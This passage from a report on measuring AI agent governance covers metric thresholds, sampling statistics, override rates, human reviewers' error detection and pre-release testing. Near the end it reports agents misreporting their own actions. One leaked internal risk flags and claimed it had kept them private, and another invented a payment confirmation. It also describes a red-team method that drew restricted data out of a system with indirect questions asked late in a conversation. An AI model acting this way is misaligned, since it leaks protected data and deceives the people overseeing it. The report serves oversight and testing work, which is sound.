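| Agents without an owner | Over 20% | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 2% | Simulation parameter |
| Workflows using minimum patient data | Below 40% | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 95% | Regulatory expectation |
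| Agents that have drifted | Over 30% | At most 15% | At most 8% | At most 3% | Assumption |
| Incidents per agent per month | Over 0.15 | At most 0.10 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.02 | Expert judgement |

A hospital reaches a level only if it meets all seven thresholds for that level. None of the thresholds is based on field data. Even "regulatory expectation" is a loose description, since the American health privacy rules that Prakash and colleagues cite require audit controls but don't set a percentage.

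Because no hospital had yet produced data on the framework, Prakash and colleagues simulated it. They invented three hospitals that started with 4, 10 and 22 agents, and simulated each for six months under four arrangements: no governance, only a register of agents, a simplified version of NIST's risk framework, and their own full framework. They ran each combination 1,000 times. The medium-sized hospital ended with 0.12 incidents per agent per month under the full framework, compared with 0.24 under the simplified NIST version. The full framework also cut the time to revoke credentials from 15.5 days to 3.1.

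These gains come largely from the simulation's inputs, which had the full framework detecting 78% to 92% of problems and the simplified NIST version only 25% to 50%. The results show what would happen if those rates were correct, but give a hospital no independent reason to believe them. Even with these favorable assumptions, only about one run in five under the full framework reached Level 2, and no run under the other arrangements did.

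Prakash and colleagues also checked whether two of the indicators, ownerless agents and drift, predicted the next month's incident rate. In the medium-sized hospital without governance, both had a correlation of about 0.6 with that rate. In the large hospital, the correlation was nearly −0.5. A low figure for either indicator therefore doesn't reliably mean fewer incidents the following month.

Two rows of the table would cause trouble in practice. The tool-call row counts calls "logged", a weaker test than the recorded policy decision in the original list. A hospital at Level 4 whose agents made a million calls a month could also still leave 50,000 unlogged. The incident rate is unstable when there are few agents. A hospital with four agents and one incident in a month has a rate of 0.25, in the Level 1 range. If it has no incidents the next month, its rate is zero and meets the Level 4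 threshold. A small hospital would learn more from the number of incidents over a year and a description of each one.

CHAI takes its figures from published research. It warns that they are reference points, not pass marks, and tells deployers to set their own thresholds from a local baseline. It reports no threshold for most metrics. It also rejects several round numbers, including 99.9% uptime for voice agents and a 90% success rate for tool execution, because the cited studies don't support them. The study cited for the share of callers who hang up covered patients' use of online health services between 1999 and 2002 and did not measure abandoned calls.

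The research behind the list is thin. According to CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development*, the coalition combined a narrative review of the literature with metrics that its members submitted. Many of the studies used simulations or early prototypes, and data on real-world outcomes was scarce. The results also go out of date quickly. CHAI cites a 2025 study that found violation rates between 0% and 62.8% across 12 models, but developers have released several generations of models since then.

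AGENTSAFE offers only an illustrative target, which is based on judgement. In the example, when a medical agent tries to open records without the patient's consent, the system must halt it within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. Khan and colleagues propose validating the framework with 50 to 100 test scenarios, but report no results.

A deployer therefore has to set most thresholds itself. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a method for evaluating generative AI in companies, includes a protocol for doing so. The business owner, the model owner, the risk function and the head of the evaluation meet before anyone has seen the results. A team that has already seen a score of 93% will find it easy to conclude that 90% is enough. For each metric, the group describes the concrete harm that a failure would cause. If there is no material harm, they keep the metric for information and don't let it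 block a release. For the rest, they ask at what level the remaining risk would become unacceptable, given how people currently review the agent's work.

### The parts of an indicator

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) lists what an organisation should write down about each security measure, including its goal, formula, target, data source, frequency and the people responsible. The list works for agents if it also includes the action that a result calls for. NIST suggests that reports mention any such action, but does not make it part of the measure's definition. An agent can make thousands of payments before the next meeting to review results, so its deployer should decide on the action beforehand.

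The table below defines the approval indicator for the refund agent of an online retailer, the shop in earlier examples:

| Part | What it settles | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why anyone needs the figure | Did a person approve every refund above $200 before the agent paid it? |
| Numerator | What counts as a success | Refunds above $200 with a valid approval dated before the payment |
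| Denominator | What the successes are a share of | All refunds above $200 that left the payment system |
| Data source | Where both numbers come from | The payment system's log and the separate approval records |
| Owner | Who answers for the result | The head of customer service; someone in finance does the calculation |
| Frequency | How soon a problem becomes visible | An immediate alert for each exception and a monthly total |
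| Threshold | When someone must act | Any result below 100%, which means a single exception |
| Action | What happens then, and who does it | The duty manager switches off the agent's access to payments until the shop finds the cause |

Someone in finance does the calculation because the head of customer service has an interest in a good result, and NIST advises that, where possible, different people should collect the data and own it. The immediate alert is included because, with only a monthly total, a gap could stay open for weeks.

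The denominator needs the most careful checking. CHAI (2026) reports that one health system found roughly three times as many agents built with approved low-code tools as use cases that had passed formal review. Suppose a hospital has 100 agents that passed review, each with an owner, and 200 others that nobody owns. The share of agents with an owner is 100% if the hospital counts only the agents in its register, but 33% if it counts every agent that is running. The hospital should take the total from a source that doesn't depend on registration, such as the system that issues logins.

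The retailer's denominator has a similar weakness. It leaves out two $150 refunds on the same order, even though together they exceed the $200 limit. The retailer can fix this by adding up the refunds on each order and comparing the total with the limit.

The data source can also fail. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. A deployer in that position can't trust any figure about its agents. If the refund agent can use an employee's login, its refunds will appear under the employee's name, and it might record an approval that appears to come from a person.

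### Six refunds without an approval

Suppose the agent handles 20,000 refunds in a month. Of these, 1,500 are above $200, and 1,494 of the 1,500 have a recorded approval:

*1,494 ÷ 1,500 = 99.6%*

A percentage suits a goal that people can only approach, such as delivering parcels on time. It does not suit the approval of large refunds, because the payment system should reject every large refund that lacks a valid approval. The expected number of exceptions is zero, so six exceptions mean that either this control or the record of it has failed, however many refunds were properly approved. If the retailer had paid 15,000 large refunds with the same six exceptions, the figure would be 99.96% instead of 99.6%, but the control would be no sounder.

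The percentage also leaves out the amounts, timing and recipients of the refunds, which determine how serious the problem is. Six refunds of $201 come to $1,206, while six of $4,000 come to $24,000. The retailer pays about 50 large refunds a day, so if all six exceptions occurred in the two days since a software update, 6% of large refunds in that period lacked an approval. At that rate there would be about 90 exceptions next month. If all six payments went to the same card, someone has probably found a way around the control and will use it again.

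The first response is the one in the definition. The duty manager switches off the agent's access to payments, and employees take over the refunds that are waiting. Someone who doesn't run the agent then traces each of the six payments through the payment log, the approval records and the agent's log of tool use. What happens next depends on the cause:

| What the retailer finds | What went wrong | What it must do |
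|---|---|---|
| An employee approved the refund in time, but the system lost the record | The evidence, though perhaps not the control | Repair the logging, recover the approval from another source and publish the corrected figure alongside the original |
| An employee approved the refund after the agent had paid it | The payment system doesn't enforce the order of events | Make it check the time of the approval, and review whether each refund was justified |
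| The payment system accepted a refund that nobody had approved | The control itself | Close the route, then search earlier months for other payments that used it |
| Several payments went to one person | Probably fraud | Treat it as a security incident, preserve the logs and try to recover the money |

Before restoring access, the retailer should test the repair by attempting unapproved refunds in several ways, including the one that worked before. Every attempt should fail. The head of customer service then signs the decision to restart and records the change in the agent's authorisation profile.

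Switching off all payments because of six refunds may seem excessive, since employees would have to handle more than 600 refunds a day. The retailer could instead block only refunds above $200, provided it can confirm that the fault doesn't affect smaller ones. It should decide this in advance, because staff may quietly ignore a threshold if the response is too disruptive. The retailer should not relax the threshold to 99.5% so that the month counts as a success. Hsu and colleagues set floors for the same reason, since a good average doesn't compensate for the failure of a critical control.

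The other 1,494 approvals could still be rubber stamps, which this indicator can't detect.

### What a clean sample can show

The approval indicator doesn't measure whether the agent paid the right people. To find out, the retailer could have an employee check a random sample of the month's refunds by hand. Even if the employee checks 300 refunds and finds nothing wrong, the sample is too small to support reporting an error rate of zero.

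If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 300 independent checks all come out clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%*

This is the basis of the earlier rule of dividing three by the number of clean trials. One per cent of 20,000 is 200, so after a perfect sample the agent could still be getting 200 refunds a month wrong. That many errors may be unlikely, and the true number could be zero, but the sample can't exclude it. If the employee had found a single mistake, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%, or more than 300 refunds. Larger samples reduce the limit slowly:

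| Independent tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Wrong refunds per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

Thirty thousand checks would take more refunds than the retailer handles in a month. Sampling therefore works well for estimating common mistakes, but it is a poor way to prove that catastrophic ones are rare. A deployer has to rely mainly on limits outside the model for catastrophic mistakes.

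The same arithmetic applies to AGENTSAFE's illustrative target of halting an agent 99.9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this target, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If they ran 100 scenarios once each and all succeeded, the failure rate could still be 3%, which is 30 times the 0.1% that the target allows.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent. If testers write 30 refund requests and reword each one ten times, the resulting 300 tests provide much less information than 300 independent tests would, because an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. The sample must also be random, so the calculation no longer applies if employees check the refunds that are easiest to look up.

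### Why one successful run is not enough

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so an agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. If an agent is right 95% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that it completes eight runs without an error is:

*0.95⁸ ≈ 66%*

If eight customers send equally difficult requests to an agent that is right 95% of the time, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them gets the wrong result. Over a month of 20,000 refunds, the same agent makes about 1,000 mistakes.

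Two measures of repeated runs have confusingly similar names. *Pass^k* is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs, and *pass@k* is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. For the agent above, pass^8 is 66% and pass@8 is almost exactly 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for eight drafts, test them and keep one that works, but it is useless for refunds because the retailer pays out on every run.

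The chance of at least one success across several runs is easy to confuse with the chance of success on every run. For financial tasks, CHAI defines its metric as the chance of at least one success, but it quotes a fall from 60% on a single run to 25% over eight. The chance of at least one success can't fall with more runs, so the quoted figure must describe success on every run.

That result also shows why the assumption of independence needs checking. If every run had the same independent 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. The actual rate of 25% suggests that the tasks differed, and that the agent was reliable on some and rarely succeeded on others. The study dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about current agents, but the method is still useful. A retailer could run each type of refund request eight times, let its agent handle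 the types it got right every time, and send the others to employees. It could not sort the requests this way using only an overall average.

Repeated runs also make an agent less likely to pass or fail a threshold by chance. CHAI cites a 2026 paper by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who found that an agent's success rate on a whole set of tests varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. An agent could therefore score 92% on one run and 88% on the next, passing a 90% threshold only the first time. The deployer should fix the number of runs before testing so that a team under pressure can't repeat the test until the agent passes. Hsu and colleagues recommend more runs when results vary or when mistakes would have more serious consequences.

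### The objection that firms count what is easy to log

Critics of indicators argue, with good evidence, that firms will measure whatever their software already records and neglect the rest. One version of CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework*, which sorts the coalition's metrics by type of action and risk, has 17 metrics for calling tools and 11 for operating a computer, but none for how agents access and interpret health data or hand information over to people and other agents. Tool calls are easy to count because they are logged, but software may not record anything that shows a handover note was misleading. CHAI openly marked 32 gaps in that version. Another version covers more types of risk, including irreversible actions and financial harm, but also has gaps.

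Researchers also favour technical metrics. A review that CHAI cites found them in 83% of studies of agents, safety assessments in 53% and human-centred assessments in only 30%.

Even a measure of outcomes can depend on what is easy to record. An incident rate includes only the incidents that someone noticed and reported, so the hospital with the worst monitoring may have the lowest rate. NIST similarly considers security data suspect if only a few parts of an organisation report incidents. Staff also have a reason to keep the incident rate low once promotions or approvals depend on it.

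Supporters of numerical indicators can reply that an easy count may still be worth having, because an agent without an owner is a real defect and finding one takes almost no effort. However, a full register is not evidence that the agents in it behave well.

A deployer can also decide what it needs to know before looking at the data. NIST recommends asking whether each figure directly shows how a control performs or tracks a material risk, though it acknowledges that it is natural to adopt whatever figures are available. An organisation should usually leave out a figure that does neither, because at the start "less is often more". For example, a company might accurately count how often outsiders scan its network, but the count is irrelevant if its goal is to keep a public website running.

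The strongest part of the reply is that a deployer can create data that no log contains. Companies already do this when they send their own employees fake phishing emails and count how many respond, which NIST gives as an example of measuring by experiment. The retailer could send its agent refund requests with known correct answers, some of them fraudulent. It could also call a random sample of customers whose refunds the agent refused. The payment log doesn't show wrongful refusals because no payment took place, so without these calls the retailer might never learn about them.

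This work is affordable, at least for a company of this size. If an employee needs five minutes to check a refund, a monthly sample of 300 takes 25 hours. But automatic counts cost less, so many firms will use only those unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator asks for more. To get comparable figures, a regulator could require at least one that firms can't take from their logs, such as the error rate in a random sample that someone outside the team has checked by hand.

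## Do override rates show that people really oversee agents?

Every approach to governing agents relies at some point on a person who can stop a bad action. IMDA suggests two figures for checking that this person is still doing the job. The override rate is the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change, and a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The response time is how long reviewers take, and a short time may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias. The approval system can record both automatically. But neither figure measures how many of the agent's wrong actions reviewers stop, which is what a deployer mainly wants to know.

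### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The override rate depends on the agent as well as the reviewers. Let *e* be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong actions that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of right actions that they reject. The override rate, *r*, is then:

*r = e·d + (1 − e)·f*

The first term counts the errors that reviewers catch, and the second counts their false alarms. The approval system records only *r*, which many combinations of the other three can produce. Suppose an online retailer's staff review 1,500 large refunds that its agent proposes in a month, and override 30 of them, or 2%. Two very different situations fit that figure:

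| | Good oversight | Poor oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed refunds that are wrong (*e*) | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong refunds that reviewers reject (*d*) | 90% | 20% |
| Right refunds that reviewers reject (*f*) | 0.2% | 0% |
| Override rate (*r*) | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong refunds caught | 27 of 30 | 30 of 150 |
| Right refunds rejected | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong refunds let through | 3 | 120 |
| Wrong refunds let through, as a share of all proposals | 0.2% | 8% |

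The last row is *e* × (1 − *d*), the share of all proposed actions that are wrong and go ahead anyway. This share is 40 times higher under poor oversight, but a manager who tracked only the override rate would see no difference.

Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction, because they had stopped looking closely, or both.

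Setting a minimum override rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it without reading any requests. A reviewer who blindly rejects every fiftieth request has an override rate of 2%, however good or bad the agent is. The definition of an override is also so broad that correcting a typo in an email counts the same as blocking a fraudulent payment. Deployers should at least count edits and rejections separately.

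IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. This can help a manager decide whose work to check first. But if most of the team approves everything without reading it, the outlier may be the only person actually reviewing.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest studies of supervision cover coding agents. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions and compared Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

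Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the data has other explanations. Claude Code required approval by default, and some users may have taken time to find the setting that turns this off. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who quit after ten.

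Like override rates, interruption rates are a poor measure of errors caught, because people also interrupt agents for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows why people stop approving each step. It covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four such messages, so someone who approved every action would face roughly 40 requests per session. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so many of the requests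 would concern choices they had already left to the agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic took the first figure as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate alone doesn't establish this, since careful users would also approve 97% of requests if nearly all of them were harmless. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have found an error.

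The approval rate also leaves out actions that nobody had to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). An override rate based only on the remaining requests could suggest adequate oversight even as people reviewed a shrinking share of the agent's actions. Deployers should therefore report the share of actions that reached a reviewer alongside the override rate.

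### How many errors reviewers catch

Experiments can measure *d* directly, because the researchers know which actions are wrong. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for Anthropic, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

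With so many testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is that the testers may not behave like ordinary users. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command, and *d* may be higher among people protecting their own work. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaced most approval requests with automatic checks. Even so, the fall during sessions is hard to reconcile with the idea that more requests mean more oversight.

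Reviewers did better with finished work, though they still missed most errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect, though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

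Knowledge of the subject helped. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of error mattered even more than knowledge, with success rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A reviewer's detection rate therefore isn't fixed, so a deployer can't take a value for *d* from someone else's study.

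A visible mistake made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had obviously failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With just 11 cases in the second group, the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, people reviewing an agent that is usually right have little to keep them alert.

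Approving an agent's actions and reviewing its finished code may also be different skills. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, notes that little is known about whether people who review code carefully are equally careful when they approve actions. A bank that tested how well its staff review finished reports might therefore learn little about how well they approve payments.

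Other experiments show that the setting affects automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public identified something themselves before seeing an AI system's suggestion. Participants in the two samples switched to a wrong suggestion at rates of only 9.0% and 3.9%. These rates can't be compared with those for missed errors in the coding studies, partly because these participants had already formed a view, while a reviewer who approves an agent's action usually sees the agent's answer first. The experiment also tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they noticed that something was missing.

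Override rates can also depend on how much effort an override takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A retailer should therefore expect staff to miss more errors if they can approve a refund with one click but must write a reason for rejecting it. It could require a reason for both decisions, as IMDA suggests for high-risk actions.

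### Does a longer review mean a better one?

Response time seems more promising than the override rate because it at least describes the reviewer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But those times cover the whole task, including the repair, so the gap may partly reflect time spent fixing the defect rather than a longer review that led to finding it.

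A study that timed only the judgement found a much smaller gap. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to decide whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct, using a record of its steps. Half of the answers were wrong. With the standard display, people who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds, and people who accepted one took 252. With an improved display, the averages were 230 and 234 seconds. These times were too similar to show who had missed the error, though the sample is small and a suggested limit of five minutes per answer probably narrowed the differences.

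On-screen activity can also be misleading. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who resolved it may have been reading or thinking, but software can't distinguish a reviewer who is thinking from one who has stepped away. A reviewer who knows that managers track response times can also wait before clicking.

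Response time is most useful when it is very short. If a refund request includes two pages of correspondence and an employee approves it in two seconds, the employee has not read it. A deployer can set a minimum plausible time for each type of request and investigate faster approvals, although a slower approval is not evidence of a careful review.

### Planting errors with known answers

The most direct remedy is to test the reviewers. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review like any other control, with timing, effectiveness and ways of failing that need direct evaluation. The World Economic Forum recommends holding regular calibration exercises using cases with known answers, rotating approvers and managing their attention.

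The retailer could do this by planting wrong refund requests in the normal queue, such as a claim for an order the customer never placed. Reviewers should not be able to tell them from real requests. The payment system must block them even if someone approves them, just as the dangerous command in Anthropic's test never ran when someone approved it. The retailer should also leave the planted cases out of its ordinary override rate, since they would raise it.

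Suppose the retailer plants 50 errors over several weeks and reviewers reject 10. The estimate of *d* is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

*1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11*

The true rate is therefore probably between about 9% and 31%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 11% to 33%. Both ranges are wide, but they rule out the 90% detection rate in the example of good oversight. To reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, the retailer would need about 250 planted errors.

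The result also lets us estimate the agent's error rate from the override rate. Suppose another employee re-examines the 30 refunds that reviewers overrode and finds that all 30 were wrong. False alarms are then zero, so *r = e·d*, and the agent's error rate is 2% ÷ 20%, or 10%. That implies 150 wrong refunds, of which 120 went through. Using the Wilson range for *d*, the number that went through is between about 60 and 240. Even the lowest figure is about 20 times the three that went through in the example of good oversight.

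The retailer could check this conclusion by re-examining a random sample of 300 approved refunds. If oversight is poor, the sample would contain about 24 wrongly approved refunds, which a careful second check should reveal. If oversight is good, it would probably contain one or none. Re-examining approvals works well when errors are common, but planted errors are more useful when real ones are too rare to appear in a sample.

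Planted cases have several limits:

- Reviewers may recognise them. A made-up customer with no order history stands out, and colleagues may warn one another. The retailer can reduce this by altering copies of real requests and changing them often, but recognition would still make *d* look too high.
- They may be easier or harder than real errors. Detection varied so much between tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study that the choice of planted errors could largely determine the score. The retailer should base them on past incidents and report results separately for each type.
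- Nobody can plant an error that nobody has thought of. A good score on false claims shows little about a new kind of fraud.
- Timing matters. Reviewers who have just learned that they missed a planted error may be unusually alert for the next one. Some cases should also come late in a shift, because detection in Anthropic's test was lowest after many requests.
- Reviewers can score well by rejecting anything unusual. The retailer should therefore include some requests that look suspicious but are right, which also gives an estimate of *f*.

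Reviewers who know that some requests are planted may also read all of them more carefully. This is welcome if the programme is permanent, but if the retailer tests for one week a year, the result describes only that week. The scores are also much better for judging the system than for judging individuals. If five reviewers each see ten planted errors and one catches two, the 95% confidence interval for that reviewer's catch rate is about 6% to 51%, which is far too wide to justify a warning or a bonus.

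### Approving each action or watching and interrupting

If reviewers catch few errors when they approve each action, a deployer might instead let the agent run while people watch and can interrupt it. Anthropic supported this approach in its February study, arguing that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. In its view, what mattered was whether people could monitor agents effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run without interruption, but the evidence of fatigue supports part of its argument.

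Strict approval rules can also lead to no review at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. Eighty of those involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Thirty-one involved requests that did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The reports can't show how often approval worked, because people rarely complain about successful reviews.

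Nobody has shown that people who monitor agents catch more errors. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 69.2% of survey respondents reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents when necessary, but 40.2% reported letting them run with little active monitoring. Several interviewees did not always read the agent's displayed reasoning closely, because there was too much of it or reading it took too much time.

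Better displays may not fix this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the relevant step. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the standard display, too small a difference to be meaningful in a study of 12 people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one. The record of an agent's steps can also be wrong. In an earlier part of the research, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to an online food order, when the basket contained only two.

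Another problem is that some actions finish before a person can intervene. A person can stop a coding agent halfway through an hour's work, but a refund may leave the account before anyone has read the log entry. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, which suggests that monitoring could cover most of them. However, its own model made that estimate with limited knowledge of what happened afterwards, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test work before releasing it. Anthropic also warned that supervision may develop differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

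Automatic checks can reduce the number of decisions left to people. The automatic system that Anthropic compared with its 1,053 participants blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

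On this evidence, requiring approval for every action is a poor default. It is better to require approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, give reviewers enough time and information to judge them, and plant errors to test whether reviewers notice. For long sequences of reversible actions, monitoring with automatic checks and hard limits is more realistic. The retailer might have staff approve large refunds but only monitor how the agent sorts incoming requests.

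A randomised trial could settle whether approving every action protects better than monitoring with the power to interrupt. Several companies would randomly assign their employees' sessions to one arrangement or the other, with the same agent and automatic checks in both. Researchers would plant the same errors in both groups, some reversible and some not, using a copy of the working system that could not send real payments. The main result would be the share of planted errors that took effect before anyone stopped them. Researchers would also record staff time and the correct actions that people blocked.

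The trial should last months, because fatigue and habit take time to develop, and employees should do their normal work, so they have a reason to care about mistakes. If approval stopped 20% of errors and monitoring stopped 30%, researchers would need about 290 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each employee saw several. If monitoring stopped more errors in both reversible and irreversible actions, rules that require approval of every action would be hard to defend. If it stopped more errors only in reversible actions, because people noticed bad payments only after the money had gone, regulators would have good reason to require approval for irreversible actions and leave the rest to deployers.

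## Do tests before release predict how an agent behaves in use?

A deployer that gives an agent more authority because of good test results assumes that those results will carry over to real work. The World Economic Forum's promotion gates depend on this assumption, as does any minimum score required for release. The evidence only partly supports it. Tests are good at finding faults that a deployer can then fix, but much worse at predicting how often an agent will fail in use.

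### What agent tests cover

IMDA lists four things to test: whether the agent completes the task accurately, whether it follows procedures and asks for approval when it should, whether it calls the right tools with the right inputs and in the right order, and how it handles errors and unusual cases. A tester of the online retailer's refund agent might check that it pays the correct amount, requests approval above $200, looks up the order before paying, and does not pay twice when the payment system is slow to respond.

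Testers have to examine every step because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct result. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea demonstrated this in June in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents built on three models 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and helping customers, with no attacker involved. They scored each run on yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and others for safe handling of data. In one task, a simulated customer pressed the agent for supplier information it wasn't allowed to disclose. In Singapore's runs of this task, two of the models met every correctness criterion every time but also broke at least one safety criterion every time.

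In another task, an agent handling a refund found internal risk flags on the customer's record and noted that it must not reveal them. It then sent them to the customer and reported that it had kept them private. In a flight-booking task, an agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared and added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. In both cases, the record of messages and tool calls showed that the agent's account was false.

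Testing a model's written answers is no substitute for testing its actions. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 sources, reports that models that refuse harmful requests in text do not reliably refuse them when using tools.

### Two tests in Singapore

In August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies began a four-month trial of computer-use agents, which operate a browser by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. *AI Agents* (2026), a summary by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance. In the website trial, the agent correctly identified faults the testers had planted, such as inactive pages and filler text. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant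 Risks* reports that the agents were almost fully accurate at entering test prompts into chatbots, but IMDA notes that they had difficulty reproducing longer responses because they relied on screenshots.

The social assistance trial tested whether the agent would leave out unnecessary personal details. The testers gave it information that the application did not require, and in "a significant number of cases" it entered some of this information anyway, occasionally after asking a person. The testers logged its reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes presumed that it should include everything it had. Telling the agent to enter only what the form asks for might correct the second mistake, but it could still misjudge which details are relevant.

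Neither IMDA nor CSA reports the number of applications tested, the share that contained unnecessary details, or the results of any retest after a fix. So a public body can't use their accounts to estimate how often its own agent would disclose too much, or to judge whether a newer agent is better.

The other test concerned an internal system at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Managers ask the system for business figures, and each should see only the domains they have access to, such as property or finance. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested these boundaries across 28 combinations of 7 user accounts and 4 domains. Its testers logged in to accounts with restricted access, started ordinary conversations and gradually introduced indirect questions about other domains. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter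 revenue. The testers compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts to recognise any leaked figures.

The system generally blocked direct requests. It also refused an indirect question at the start of a new session, but complied when testers asked the same question after several legitimate ones. The leak depended on both the indirect wording and the longer conversation. Knovel would have missed it by asking every question in a new session, yet it could easily occur in normal use, when people ask several questions in a row.

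After City Developments fixed the leak, Knovel tested again and confirmed that it was closed. But the system had begun refusing to explain how it reached its answers, although it had explained this properly before. The two rounds covered about 1,000 interactions and took Knovel roughly 240 hours. Knovel graded each test as a pass or a fail but published no totals, so outsiders don't know how many of the 28 combinations leaked. The published results stop before the launch, so they can't show whether the tests predicted the system's behaviour in use.

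### Flawed tasks and flawed scoring

Developers often compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent succeeds at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the scoring marks a task as passed if and only if the agent succeeded.

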